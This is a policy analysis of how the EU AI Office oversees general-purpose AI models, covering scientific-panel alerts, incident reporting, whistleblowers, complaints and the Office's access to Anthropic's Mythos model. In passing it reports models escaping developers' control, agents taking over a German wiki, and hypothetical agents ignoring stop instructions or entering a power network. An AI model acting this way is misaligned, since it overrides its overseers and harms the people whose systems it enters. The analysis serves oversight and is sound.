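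The Digital Omnibus has added to the Office's workload by making it supervise some AI systems as well as models. Many of these systems have large numbers of users, so they may produce a steady stream of complaints that leaves the Office less time for models that are not yet public. Investigating a chatbot can also reveal weaknesses in the model behind it, but if a customer complaint prompted the investigation, the chatbot is already on the market.

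The Commission can buy in some of the expertise it needs. It has invited bids for technical assistance on AI safety, including one lot for evaluating the safety and security of AI agents. Mätzler notes that the Office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing. Contractors can supply skills faster than the Commission can recruit officials, and the Office can hire different specialists for biology and hacking. The Office still needs enough experts of its own to choose the right tests and notice when a contractor has missed something.

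The Office is also still developing standards for outside testers. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* summarises a workshop the Office held on their qualifications and independence. In November 2026, the Office invited experts to another workshop, planned for January 2027, on "embedded evaluations", in which independent evaluators work with a company over an extended period and have access to its models, systems, staff and documents similar to an employee's.

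The European Commission's *Call for participants* asks whether such evaluators should see training data, incident records, models that exist only inside the company, and records of how the company uses its models internally. It also asks whether they should get advance notice of new training methods, who should judge their qualifications, and how to settle disputes if they want to widen an investigation. Finally, it asks whether individual evaluators should rotate, since people who spend months inside a company may come to see its risks the way its staff do.

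Embedded evaluators could avoid much of the delay in a formal evaluation, because they would already have access when a new model finished training. They could also compare what a company tells the Office with what its engineers see every day. But Article 92 provides for evaluations of a particular model for a stated purpose, and does not obviously allow evaluators to stay in a laboratory permanently. Unless the Commission finds a legal basis for this, it will probably need companies to agree to let the evaluators in.

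## What can the independent scientific panel add?

Article 68 of the Act (ai-act-law.eu edition) provides for a scientific panel of independent experts to support the AI Office's small staff. The panel advises on which models to classify as posing systemic risk, helps develop tests and assists national authorities on request. It can also warn the Office about a model on its own initiative.

### The qualified alert

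According to springlex.netlify.app's *Article 90 Alerts of systemic risks by the scientific panel*, the panel can send the Office a formal warning, called a qualified alert. It can do so if it has "reason to suspect" that a general-purpose model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at EU level or meets the Article 51 conditions for the systemic-risk class.

An alert about a concrete risk can concern any general-purpose model. If hospitals in many countries used the same model and it often recommended dangerous drug doses, the panel could issue an alert even if the model was far less capable than the leading ones. The panel could issue an alert about Article 51 if a company trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP and never notified the Commission, or if a model below that threshold seemed as capable as the leading ones. In both cases the panel needs grounds for suspicion but does not need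 proof.

The alert must describe the relevant facts, give the panel's reasons and name a point of contact at the provider. The panel can add anything else it considers relevant, including information it gathered itself. It can easily find a contact at a large company, but may find it harder for a free open-source model from outside the EU, whose developer might not need an EU representative.

After informing the AI Board, the Commission may respond to an alert from the panel by demanding information, evaluating the model or requiring corrective measures. An alert can also lead it to designate the model as posing systemic risk (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, 2026). The Commission does not have to use these powers, and it can normally use them without an alert.

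An alert might still widen what the Commission can ask about a model outside the systemic-risk class. Article 91 limits requests for information to matters of compliance, but Article 90 lets the Commission use its powers after an alert "for the purpose of assessing the matter", and the matter could include the model's abilities. The provider could argue that each power's own conditions still apply after an alert. No court seems to have ruled on this.

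### From one member's suspicion to a decision

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the procedure for alerts. Suppose a panel member downloads an open-weight model that took 8 × 10^24 FLOP to train and finds that it can break into well-protected networks. The member can start preparing an alert at any time, without permission from the Office or the panel's chair. This work appears to be unpaid, because the regulation provides for paying experts only for tasks the Office has requested.

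The regulation then requires at least a simple majority of all panel members, not just of those voting, to adopt the alert. With 60 members, that means 31 votes. If only 40 members vote, about 78% of them must be in favour.

A silence procedure, in which a proposal normally passes unless someone objects by a deadline, could make this easier. The regulation requires the panel's rules of procedure to cover voting by silence, but does not specify whether silence can count towards the 31. The Commission does not seem to have published those rules yet.

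The panel sends the adopted alert to the Office through a secure interface, and can later use the interface to correct or withdraw the alert. The Office has two weeks from receiving a complete alert to decide whether to use its powers under Articles 91 to 93, and must close the alert if it decides not to. The deadline applies only to this decision. If the Office decided within two weeks to send the developer of the hacking model a list of questions, it would meet the deadline even if the answers took another month.

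The Office can also ask the panel for more information before it decides. The alert is then incomplete until the panel supplies that information, so the two weeks start again when it arrives. The following example shows the effect of two such requests.

| Date in 2027 | Event | Office's deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | The Office receives the alert | 15 March |
| 12 March | The Office asks for the full test records | None until the panel answers |
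| 26 March | The panel sends them | 9 April |
| 7 April | The Office asks the panel to repeat one test | None until the panel answers |
| 21 April | The panel sends the results | 5 May |

So a decision due after two weeks would arrive after about nine weeks. The regulation does not limit the number of requests. Some delay may be worthwhile, since the Office might otherwise have to close a promising alert for lack of evidence. The Office can start its own inquiries while it waits, because its powers don't depend on a complete alert.

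The rules work less well when the right response to an alert is to designate the model. The power to designate is in Article 52, which is not on the list of measures that keep an alert open. Read literally, the regulation would require the Office to close an alert about an unlisted systemic-risk model unless it also used another power, such as requesting information. The Office could still designate the model afterwards, so the problem mainly affects record-keeping.

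The regulation does not require the Office to give reasons for closing an alert. The Office must inform the Board before it takes measures, but has no express duty to tell the Board about an alert it has closed. National governments might therefore not learn of a mistaken decision to do nothing. If the Office does act, the panel advises the Commission on the measures through a rapporteur (the expert who leads a task) and two contributors.

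### What the panel can see

Panel members can test a public model as any customer could, read published research and talk to other experts. They have no other direct access to companies' models or files, and they need the Office's help to see a company's internal documents.

A rapporteur can ask the Office to have the Commission request information from a provider if at least a third of the panel's members (20 of 60) authorise it. The rapporteur must show that the task is impossible without the documents and that the request covers no more than necessary. The Office has two weeks from receiving a complete request to decide. It can refuse if it finds the request unnecessary or disproportionate, but must give the panel its reasons. It also reports regularly to the Board on these requests.

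A member who starts an alert alone may not be able to use this procedure, because only an appointed rapporteur can make the request and the panel does not appoint its own rapporteurs. One article of the regulation says the Commission appoints them in consultation with the chair. Another refers to appointment by the panel's Secretariat, which the Office runs with the Commission's Joint Research Centre. Either way, the member needs the Commission's cooperation before collecting the 20 signatures.

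Even after the company answers, only the rapporteur and contributors can see the documents, and only for a limited time. The rapporteur must first promise to use them only for the stated purpose and explain how the experts will keep them confidential. The Office can still deny access if it foresees a security risk.

These limits protect trade secrets, but they make it harder to adopt an alert based on secret evidence. Suppose the rapporteur and two contributors find a test report showing that a model can help design a dangerous virus. They need at least 28 more votes from colleagues who have not seen the report. The regulation does not specify how much the three can tell the others, so they might have to ask their colleagues to trust them or rely on public evidence that supports the same conclusion.

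The panel can also hold hearings to gather evidence. If at least three members ask for one, the chair may have the Secretariat organise it. The Commission must publish a list of participants and the hearing's conclusions. Such publicity suits a discussion with academics about how to test models, but an engineer worried about an employer's unreleased model would probably not want to be named publicly.

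### Evidence about an unreleased model

The panel could most easily warn the Office of an unreleased model if it suspected the model had passed the compute threshold. Outsiders can often estimate training compute from a company's chips and the length of the training run. For example, 100,000 chips, each effectively performing 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, would perform about 2 × 10^26 FLOP in 60 days. If the company had said it was training a new model on this cluster, the panel would have good reason to suspect that the run exceeded the threshold of 10^25 FLOP, even if it used only a tenth of that capacity.

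Such an alert would add little if the company had already notified the Commission. It would be more useful if the company had not, since the Office might otherwise have no reason to ask. But the companies most likely to hide a training run may also hide where their chips are and what the chips are being used for.

A suspicion about what the model can do needs other evidence. Members could use:

- the company's statements about the coming model, and its published tests of the previous one
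- their own research on models already on the market, for example if it shows that a new training method greatly improves hacking skills
- information from employees or outside testers, as far as these people are free to speak
- traces outside the laboratory, such as another company's logs after a model under test has reached its systems

A company's earlier models and its claims about the next one can support a forecast, but not a finding about a particular model. If a company's last model could almost design a working virus and the company promises a much stronger successor, concern is reasonable, but the successor may be weak at biology or have better safeguards. Traces outside the laboratory can be much more specific, but they appear only after something has gone wrong.

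Outside testers may know more, but the European Commission's independence rules keep some of them off the panel. Panel members may not work for a provider during their term, or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. Providers usually give outside testers access to unreleased models under a contract, and often require confidentiality. A strict reading of the contract rule would exclude many of the people with the newest information, and even if a looser reading let them join, they might not be free to share what they learned.

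Company documents would be the best evidence, but the legal doubts about unreleased models also apply to the panel. A company could argue that Article 90, like the Commission's own powers, does not cover a model still in development, and that the panel therefore cannot issue an alert about it.

The panel would have a stronger case if the new version came from the same pre-training run as a released model, because the Commission treats both as one model. It could also send its concerns to the Office as ordinary advice. That would not start the two-week period, but the Office could use the information to question the company. Before release, the panel can probably suggest what the Office should investigate more often than it can show that a particular model is dangerous.

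### Who sits on the panel

The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced the appointment of 60 experts on 1 June 2026. Their two-year terms are renewable. The members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair. According to the Commission's page on the panel, most members work in academia and the others for public-sector, independent research or civil society organisations. Their expertise includes testing models, cyber offence, the security of AI companies and measuring compute.

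Yoshua Bengio and Matthias Samwald, who helped draft the Code's safety chapter, are both members of the panel. They know what companies promised to report, so they should be well placed to notice what is missing. But they may find it harder than a newcomer would to see weaknesses in the Code.

Nationality played a large part in the selection. Under the regulation, at least four-fifths of the experts must come from the EU or from Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway, with no more than three from any one of these countries. The Commission must also appoint at least one from each, if a qualified candidate applies and the panel still covers the necessary fields. The published list has 49 members from these countries, one more than the minimum of 48, including at least one from every EU member state. The other 11 include experts from the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and China.

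Before the appointments, Zenner objected in *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* (2025) that national governments had pressed the Commission to include these quotas. Zenner, an adviser to a member of the European Parliament, doubted that every small country had an expert in the most advanced models, and wanted independent testers with direct experience of finding dangerous abilities and younger researchers who would do the work themselves.

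The objection is partly right, because the quotas narrowed the choice of experts in a young field. But nationality does not determine where someone works or what they know, and an expert from Malta may have spent years testing models in London. A range of expertise also has some value, since the panel must judge manipulation, threats to fundamental rights and other risks that a specialist in hacking might overlook. The drawback is that only some members can judge the technical evidence in any one alert.

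The members act in a personal capacity and may not take instructions from anyone. They must declare any interest that could reasonably seem to compromise their independence, including relevant circumstances of close family members. The Commission must publish these declarations. It can dismiss an expert who breaks these rules and appoint a replacement from a reserve list.

Zenner accepted that some of the best experts would have research grants or other ties to industry, as long as enough members had none. That seems sensible for a panel of 60, because one member with a hidden interest has little influence over a vote that needs 31. The same member could have much more influence as rapporteur and one of only three people with access to a company's documents. The Secretariat therefore needs to check for conflicts before each task as well as at appointment.

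The panel is more independent of the companies than of the Commission. The Commission selects the members, decides whether to renew their terms, appoints the chair on the panel's recommendation and pays for the work it requests. Members can still start an alert that the Office doesn't want, but they would depend on the Office for documents and administrative support.

### A year of waiting

In July 2025, the Commission planned to rely on qualified alerts from the panel until its own full powers over model providers began in August 2026, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap*. The Commission thought the Office could act on these alerts from August 2025 to assess systemic risks and models' capabilities. It also hoped the prospect of alerts would encourage companies to adopt the Code of Practice.

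But there was no panel yet. The Commission had opened its search on 16 June 2025, and experts could apply until 14 September, six weeks after providers' duties began. The Commission announced the members eight and a half months later, so nobody could issue an alert for ten of the 12 months in which it had planned to rely on them.

An earlier panel of 60 experts looking for signs of danger would have been useful during that year. An alert from the panel could have supported a designation, but the Office would still have needed the company's cooperation to investigate.

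The panel's most visible work so far began with a special meeting on 9 October 2026, after models had escaped from their developers' control. Executive Vice-President Virkkunen took part. According to the European Commission, the experts also discussed recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, and how well people can monitor models. The panel then contributed questions to the Office's requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

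This help did not require a qualified alert. Experts can improve a request for information by asking for a particular log or spotting a loophole in a draft question, and they can do so within days if the Office involves them early. Here, though, they were helping the Office investigate events it already knew about.

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the panel's chair and vice-chair met the AI Board and the Advisory Forum, which represents industry, academia and civil society, in November to discuss how the three bodies could work together. The panel first met in person on 23 November. It was still defining its first work on evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Members could also propose topics.

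There is no public sign that the panel had issued a qualified alert by early December 2026. The European Commission's account of the November meeting describes the panel's contribution to enforcement but does not mention an alert. An unannounced alert is possible, because the regulation does not include alerts in the list of what the Secretariat must publish. When the Commission was drafting the rules, the Future of Life Institute proposed adding alerts to that list, with identifying details removed. This would have let outsiders see how often the panel warned the Office while limiting the harm to a company under suspicion.

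### Speed against certainty

The European Commission justified the majority rule by citing how an alert could affect the provider. If news of an alert leaked, customers might leave and the provider's share price might fall, even if the Office later found nothing wrong. Requiring 31 votes makes it hard for a few members with a grudge, a hidden interest or a weak theory to cause such harm. It also gives the Office a reason to take each alert seriously.

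An alert does not by itself oblige the company to do anything. The Office evaluates it first and can close it within two weeks. A false alarm would take up some officials' time and perhaps harm a company's reputation, while a missed warning could leave a dangerous model on the market. An alert needs the support of 31 panel members. Oddly, a request that can lead to a binding demand for a company's documents needs only 20, although the Office has to approve it.

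A majority also does not guarantee a better technical judgement. If only ten members can assess evidence about hacking, at least 21 others have to support the alert for it to pass. Those others can ask useful questions and notice poor reasoning, but they will mostly have to trust the specialists on the central point.

How much the delay matters depends on when the suspicion arises. Suppose a panel member becomes suspicious of a model when its pre-training ends, eight weeks before its planned release. The member might need two weeks to write an alert and another week to win the vote. If the Office then took its full two weeks, it would decide after five weeks, leaving three before release.

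If the panel requests company documents, the process could take ten weeks: one to gather 20 signatures, two for the Office's approval, three for the company's answer, one to read it, one to vote on the alert and two for the Office's decision. The model would already have been on the market for two weeks. Getting the documents would cause most of the delay, and abolishing the vote would save only one week.

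The panel could shorten that week by setting a voting deadline of two or three days for urgent cases. Its rules of procedure cannot lower the majority, because the regulation sets it as a minimum. A member can also call the Office, which is probably the fastest way to pass on a suspicion. The formal alert matters more if the Office is reluctant to act, because an alert requires it to make a decision.

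The Commission could amend the regulation to reduce the delay while keeping most of the majority rule's protection. For example, it could let ten members send a confidential provisional alert that starts the two-week period at once and lapses unless a majority confirms it within a week. The Office could begin its assessment while the rest of the panel examined the evidence, but would take no formal measures against the company based on the alert until the panel had voted.

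## What does the Office learn after release from incidents, insiders and customers?

The scientific panel can warn the Office only if its members find grounds for suspicion. A developer, its staff and its customers are often better placed to notice a problem, because they work with the model every day.

### The duty to report serious incidents

*Article 55*, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to "keep track of, document, and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures. The provider must report this information to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities.

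The Act does not define undue delay in days. The Code of Practice sets fixed deadlines for its signatories to make a first report, depending on the kind of harm. The Future of Life Institute's edition of the safety chapter lists them as follows.

| What the model directly or indirectly led to | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
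| A serious cybersecurity breach, such as a cyberattack or the theft of a model's weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to physical or mental health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

Providers have longer to report a death than a cyberattack, probably because an attack can still be spreading, while it may take time to establish whether a chatbot contributed to a death. The Code sets these deadlines in calendar days, not the business days it uses for Model Reports.

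The reporting period starts when the company becomes aware that its model played a part in the incident. The company must report even without proof if it suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that the model led to the harm. The Code allows later reports in exceptional circumstances, which it does not define.

In the first report, the company gives the dates of the incident, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model involved and the evidence of its involvement. It also explains how it has responded and what it recommends the authorities do. If it doesn't know something yet, it has to say so in the report.

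The company must send an intermediate report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of the resolution. By then it must have analysed the cause, including what people typed in, what the model produced and which safeguards failed. It must keep its records for at least five years.

The Commission published a template for these reports on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. The law firm act legal notes in its guide, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, that the template has no field to show whether a report is initial, intermediate or final.

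Companies that have not signed the Code, such as Meta, have only the Act's general wording to follow. If one of them took three weeks to report a cyberattack, the Commission would have to show that the delay was undue.

### From an attack to the final report

Suppose criminals use a signatory's model to break into a European logistics company and copy its customer records. The dates below assume that the developer uses all the time it is allowed.

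| Date in 2027 | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 March | The criminals break in |
| 10 March | The logistics company discovers the break-in |
| 26 March | Its investigators suspect that an AI model wrote the attack software, and ask the developer to check its logs |
| 29 March | The developer finds the criminals' account, and the clock starts |
| 3 April | Last day for the first report |
| 1 May | Last day for an intermediate report |
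| 29 May | Last day for a second intermediate report |
| 10 June | The developer completes its corrective measures |
| 9 August | Last day for the final report |

The Office would receive the first report 33 days after the attack, because the five-day reporting period would not start until 28 days after it. If the developer's own monitoring had detected the criminals on 1 March, the report would have been due by 6 March. If neither company had noticed anything, the Office would have received no report.

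The Code's wording allows two readings of when the reporting period began. The Office could argue that it began on 26 March, when the investigators gave the developer a reason to suspect its model, and that the report was therefore due by 31 March. The developer could answer that a question from a stranger did not make it aware of anything until it had checked its logs.

The deadlines depend on when a company becomes aware of an incident, so a company that monitors its model poorly can report late without missing a deadline. To try to prevent this, the Code commits signatories to checking police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases for incidents, and to telling customers and users how to report a problem. The Future of Life Institute's overview of the Code describes other monitoring methods, including rewards for people who find flaws, privacy-preserving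 logs and checks for breaches of the rules of use. But signatories only have to consider using these methods to find incidents, so two of them could notice the same kind of attack weeks apart. A developer that lets people download its model has even less information, because it normally gets no logs from copies on other people's computers.

The developer also has a lot of influence over when an incident counts as resolved. Under the Code, an incident is resolved once the developer has adopted measures to repair the harm, if possible, and to assess and reduce the related systemic risks. The analysis of the cause may be the most useful part of the reports for judging the developer's next model, which may rely on the same safeguards. The developer has to include what it knows about the cause in the intermediate reports, but the full analysis is due only with the final one. In the example, the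 developer could release a successor in July before the Office learned exactly which safeguard had failed.

### Events that may go unreported

Article 3(49) of the Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The Code adds cybersecurity breaches to this list, but its glossary gives the Act's definitions priority over its own wording.

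A company could therefore argue that it has to report a break-in only if it also caused one of the harms in the Act. The Office could often reply that stealing customer records breaches data protection rules, which protect a fundamental right. That reply would be weaker if the intruder had seen only software code. The European Commission's draft guidance on serious incidents (2025) does not help much, because it covers high-risk AI systems and leaves out the reporting duty for models. Lawyers have disagreed about the break-ins of summer 2026. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that one of them was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

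The Code's reporting commitment covers a model's entire life, including before release. If thieves copied the weights of a model still in testing, a signatory would have five days to tell the Office, which might learn of the model from that report. The Act may not require such a report, because it is unclear how far it covers unreleased models.

Neither the Act nor the Code requires a separate report on a near miss, which the Code defines as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. For example, a model might find a way into a power company's network before an engineer notices and disconnects it. Near misses could give the Office its best warnings, because nobody has suffered harm yet. The Office might read about one in an updated Model Report, or in a later incident report if the company thinks the two events are connected.

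However, companies sometimes report incidents that the Act may not require them to report. In September 2026, the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed a serious incident report because its agents, AI programs that carry out tasks on their own, had taken over a German wiki. In *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, Hennis (2026) doubts that the event met the Act's definition of a serious incident, since nobody died, critical infrastructure kept running and the wiki was dormant. Hennis thinks the Code made filing easier by stating that a report "is not an admission of wrongdoing".

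The case is less reassuring about how quickly the Office hears of incidents. The agents' activity on the wiki dated back to the spring, and Hennis cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's leadership knew about it for weeks before saying anything publicly. The Commission did not disclose when OpenAI's report arrived or which provision OpenAI filed it under, so outsiders cannot tell whether the Office heard within days or months.

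### The Whistleblower Tool

A company's staff can report to the AI Office without waiting for an incident. The Office opened its Whistleblower Tool in November 2025, four months after the drafters of the Code's safety chapter had called for a dedicated channel. People can use it if they have a professional connection to a provider of general-purpose models, or of AI systems that the Office supervises. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) lists employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies as examples. An outside tester under contract to a developer would probably qualify too.

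Whistleblowers can submit a report and supporting documents in any official EU language without giving their names. They can then use a secure inbox to follow the case and answer the Office's questions anonymously. Three staff members receive all reports, and the Office needs a whistleblower's consent to share identifying information with third parties, according to AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025). AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers in AI, advised the Office on the channel's policies. It considers the safeguards promising but could not verify how they work in practice.

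The Office promises to confirm receipt of a report within seven working days and to say within 14 working days whether it can handle the case. It gives feedback on what it has done within three months, or six in exceptional cases. The Office can act on a report well before it sends feedback, as it would need to if the developer planned to launch the model in eight weeks.

An employer may still guess who sent a report through the tool. If only ten people have seen a bad test result and the Office asks about that test, the company has a short list of suspects. The Office could reduce this risk by asking for all the company's results on the same subject, although these would take longer to prepare and read.

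Legal protection matters more once an employer has identified a whistleblower. Until August 2026, whistleblowers had little to rely on besides confidentiality. Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* quotes the Commission's warning that the law did not protect them against retaliation for breaching a non-disclosure agreement. Since 2 August 2026, reports about breaches of the AI Act have fallen under the EU's Whistleblower Directive, which prohibits retaliation such as dismissal or demotion. AIWI explains that whistleblowers need reasonable grounds to believe that their information was true and might show a breach, but don't have to prove one.

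This protection covers people whose employment contracts fall under EU law. An engineer in California can use the tool, but the Directive would not protect them from dismissal. This is a serious limit because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI are all based in the United States, and much of what the Office would want to know about their next models is probably known only to staff there. AIWI suggests that some of these staff may have protection under the whistleblower program of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervises financial markets. That protection depends on showing that the company materially misled its shareholders, and it requires a separate procedure.

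The Code gives staff outside the EU weaker protection. It mentions not retaliating against people who tell the authorities about systemic risks, wherever they work, but only as an example of a healthy risk culture. The Office would view a signatory less favourably for firing a whistleblower in California, but the whistleblower could not use the Code to get the job back.

The Office is more likely to learn about a model before its release through the Whistleblower Tool than through any other channel in this section. An engineer could tell the Office that a company is training a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP and has not notified the Commission, or that managers have cut a month of safety tests to a week to meet a launch date. The Office would have to check the claim, since an anonymous report may be mistaken or malicious, but it could then question the company before the company releases the model.

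People may still hesitate to report, because a dangerous model is not in itself a breach of the Act. Suppose a developer has notified the Commission and is testing its model properly, but an employee is alarmed by how well the model designs viruses. The employee can send a report, since the Office welcomes information about "activities that could endanger fundamental rights, health, or public trust". But the Directive might not protect someone who had no reason to suspect a breach of the law. This is even harder for an employee to judge when the model is unreleased, because the legal position of such models is uncertain.

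### Complaints from customers and the public

Two further channels accept complaints, but not anonymous ones. The European Commission lets downstream providers, which build on someone else's model, complain about breaches of Articles 53 to 55, which contain most of the model providers' duties. Any person or organisation can use the general complaint tool, but the Commission excludes breaches of those articles.

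| | Downstream provider's complaint | General complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Article 89(2) | Article 85 |
| About whom | A provider that has placed a general-purpose model on the EU market | The provider or deployer (professional user) of an AI system that only the Office supervises |
| What the sender must supply | Name, contact details, proof of being a downstream provider, reasons and enough information to assess the claim | Name, the country where it happened and a detailed description |
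| What the Office promises | To examine the information confidentially and to say if the complaint is ineligible | To treat the complaint confidentially and to say if it is outside the Office's remit |

On its pages, the Commission does not promise an investigation or set a deadline for a decision in either case. The Office may pass a general complaint to a national authority if the sender consents.

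Downstream providers can be well-informed sources for the Office. The Future of Life Institute points out that they receive documentation from the model's developer and know the model better than an ordinary user. Suppose a company runs a customer service agent on another company's model, and the agent starts ignoring instructions to stop after an update. The company running the agent can compare its behaviour with the documentation and send the Office the logs.

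A customer may prefer to settle a problem privately rather than complain to the Office, because its product depends on the developer. Even if the Office keeps the complaint confidential, the developer may recognise the fault from an earlier support request. The complaint will also nearly always come after release, since giving customers access already counts as release. At best, a company with early access might complain before the general public can use the model.

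Ordinary users can complain about a chatbot, but not about its developer's failure to test the model inside it. Users will find it hard to distinguish the two kinds of problem from the outside. If a chatbot explains how to make a poison, for example, a user cannot tell whether the company forgot to add a filter or trained the model badly.

A university researcher who discovers a dangerous ability in a model has no obvious formal channel for reporting it, unless they also work with the developer or build products on the model. The researcher can publish the finding, tell the developer, write to a member of the scientific panel or perhaps complain to a national authority. The Future of Life Institute argues that Article 85 might allow complaints about breaches by model providers, because it does not limit complaints to breaches concerning AI systems. The authority would have to take the complaint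 into account and could ask the Commission to act. The Institute acknowledges that nobody has confirmed this reading in practice.

### Requests from national authorities

Article 88(2) (activeMind.legal, *Article 88*) lets a market surveillance authority ask the Commission to use its powers over a model's provider if this is "necessary and proportionate" to help with the authority's own tasks. It sets no deadline for an answer and does not oblige the Commission to agree.

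A stricter rule, Article 75(3), requires the AI Office to provide information about the model underlying a high-risk AI system if an authority cannot finish investigating the system without it. For example, an authority might find that recruitment software ranks women below equally qualified men, but be unable to tell whether the bias comes from the software or the model. If the Office did not have the information the authority needed, it would probably have to ask the model's developer, and could learn about a weakness that affects many other products.

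This route has probably had little use so far, because the main rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet. It also starts with a finished product, so it is better for finding flaws in widely used models than for warning the Office about new ones.

### No published figures

The Commission does not seem to have published how many serious incident reports, whistleblower reports, complaints or requests from national authorities it has received. Its pages on the Whistleblower Tool and the two complaint channels give no figures. Uuk reports that the AI Office presented an overview of technological developments, including incidents, to the Advisory Forum in November 2026, but no count seems to have become public.

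The OpenAI filing shows that at least one company has used the incident channel. No comparable public evidence exists for the Whistleblower Tool, so outsiders cannot tell whether the new legal protection has encouraged more people to come forward. The Office could publish annual totals for each channel without naming anyone, which would help answer this.

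## How did the Office get access to Claude Mythos in 2026?

On 7 April 2026, the US company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and restricted it to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model surpassed all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws, and had already found thousands of serious ones, including a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Eleven partners, including Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations could use it to find and fix flaws in important software. No EU agency got access until September.

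### Anthropic's reasons

A model that can help a company repair its software can also help a criminal attack it. In its May progress report, *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic wrote that no company, including Anthropic, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such models. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), it wrote that it expected many competitors to have similar models within 6 to 12 months and wanted defenders to prepare before then.

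These reasons explain why Anthropic kept the model from the public, but not why EU authorities had to wait when government organisations elsewhere had tested it. *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* (Schaefer, 2026) reported that Washington opposed wider access on security grounds. It also quoted Harry Law, a Cambridge researcher, who thought Anthropic might want only the best outside testers and the smallest risk of leaks. Law called the AI Office "an unknown quantity", in contrast to the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body with a record of testing advanced models.

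### What the Office knew in the spring

The AI Office had held regular technical meetings with Anthropic under the Code of Practice since August 2025, according to ICT Business' *EU Pushes for Access to Anthropic's Mythos*. Anthropic's staff started using an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, six weeks before the announcement, so the company could have mentioned the model at one of these meetings, but there is no public evidence that it did. In April, The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* said it was unclear whether the talks had covered Mythos.

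By mid-April, the Commission had "received certain information", its spokesman Thomas Regnier said in PYMNTS's *Anthropic Briefs EU Regulators on Mythos Cybersecurity Concerns*. On 17 April, Landauro (2026) reported in Reuters' *Anthropic talks to EU, including on its cyber security models, Commission says* that the Commission and Anthropic were discussing the company's models, including cyber models not yet available in the EU. Regnier argued that the Code obliged Anthropic to assess and reduce risks even from a service that "may or may not be offered in Europe". By 4 May, Anthropic had briefed the Commission on technical details of Mythos's cyber capabilities and risks, according to Reuters' *European Commission is in contact with Anthropic on Mythos, Dombrovskis says* (2026).

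Two days later, AI Office director Lucilla Sioli told a European Parliament committee that the Office had analysed the model and found significant capabilities. According to LaCasse's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, Sioli linked the model's hacking skills to gains in its other abilities and expected more such models soon. But she confirmed that the talks had not given the Office access to the model. The Office had presumably based its analysis on Anthropic's briefings and published material.

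That was enough for the Office to learn that Mythos Preview was unusually good at hacking. But without access to the model, the Office could not check whether Anthropic's testers had missed something, or test the model against the kind of network a European hospital runs.

The UK institute could run its own tests. It published results within six days of the announcement, according to Farrell (2026) in *How the EU and UK Can Learn From Anthropic's Mythos*. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the institute's simulated attack on a company network. It completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, according to CMS's *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*.

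The institute has no legal power over developers and relies on their goodwill. Farrell credits part of its success to unusually flexible hiring, including paying technical experts double the normal civil service salary. The AI Office offered its technology specialists one-year contracts, for at most six years in total.

### Why the Commission could only ask

Agence Europe reported that Executive Vice-President Virkkunen told a member of Parliament that complying with requests for information and, where necessary, access to models would become mandatory only in August. Until then, the Code committed Anthropic mainly to sending documents rather than letting the Office test its models.

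The Commission could already have designated Mythos Preview as posing systemic risk, but by 12 May it had not, according to Schaefer. The law firm CMS doubted that designation would be productive, and designation would not have let the Office test the model.

The Commission had some informal leverage. Regnier warned that once its powers began, the Commission would make sure to get access if needed. OpenAI also offered the EU its own cyber model in May, which made Anthropic's restrictions look less inevitable.

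### Was Mythos on the EU market?

The duties tied to release depended on whether Anthropic had placed the model on the EU market. Anthropic's wording leaves this unclear. In the model's system card, a public account of its abilities and safety tests, Anthropic writes that it decided to release the model to a small number of partners, but also that "the model has not been released".

A model can be on the market even if it has only a few customers, and Anthropic supplied Claude Mythos through its API and cloud services. It gave participants up to $100 million in credits, after which they would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. This looks like ordinary commercial supply, so the main question is whether any of it took place in the EU.

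The Commission's statement on 17 April suggests that it thought Mythos Preview was not on the EU market. This became less clear on 2 June, when Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, provided they met its security requirements. Anthropic's announcement did not list the countries. If even one power company in the EU got an account, Mythos Preview was probably on the EU market from then on.

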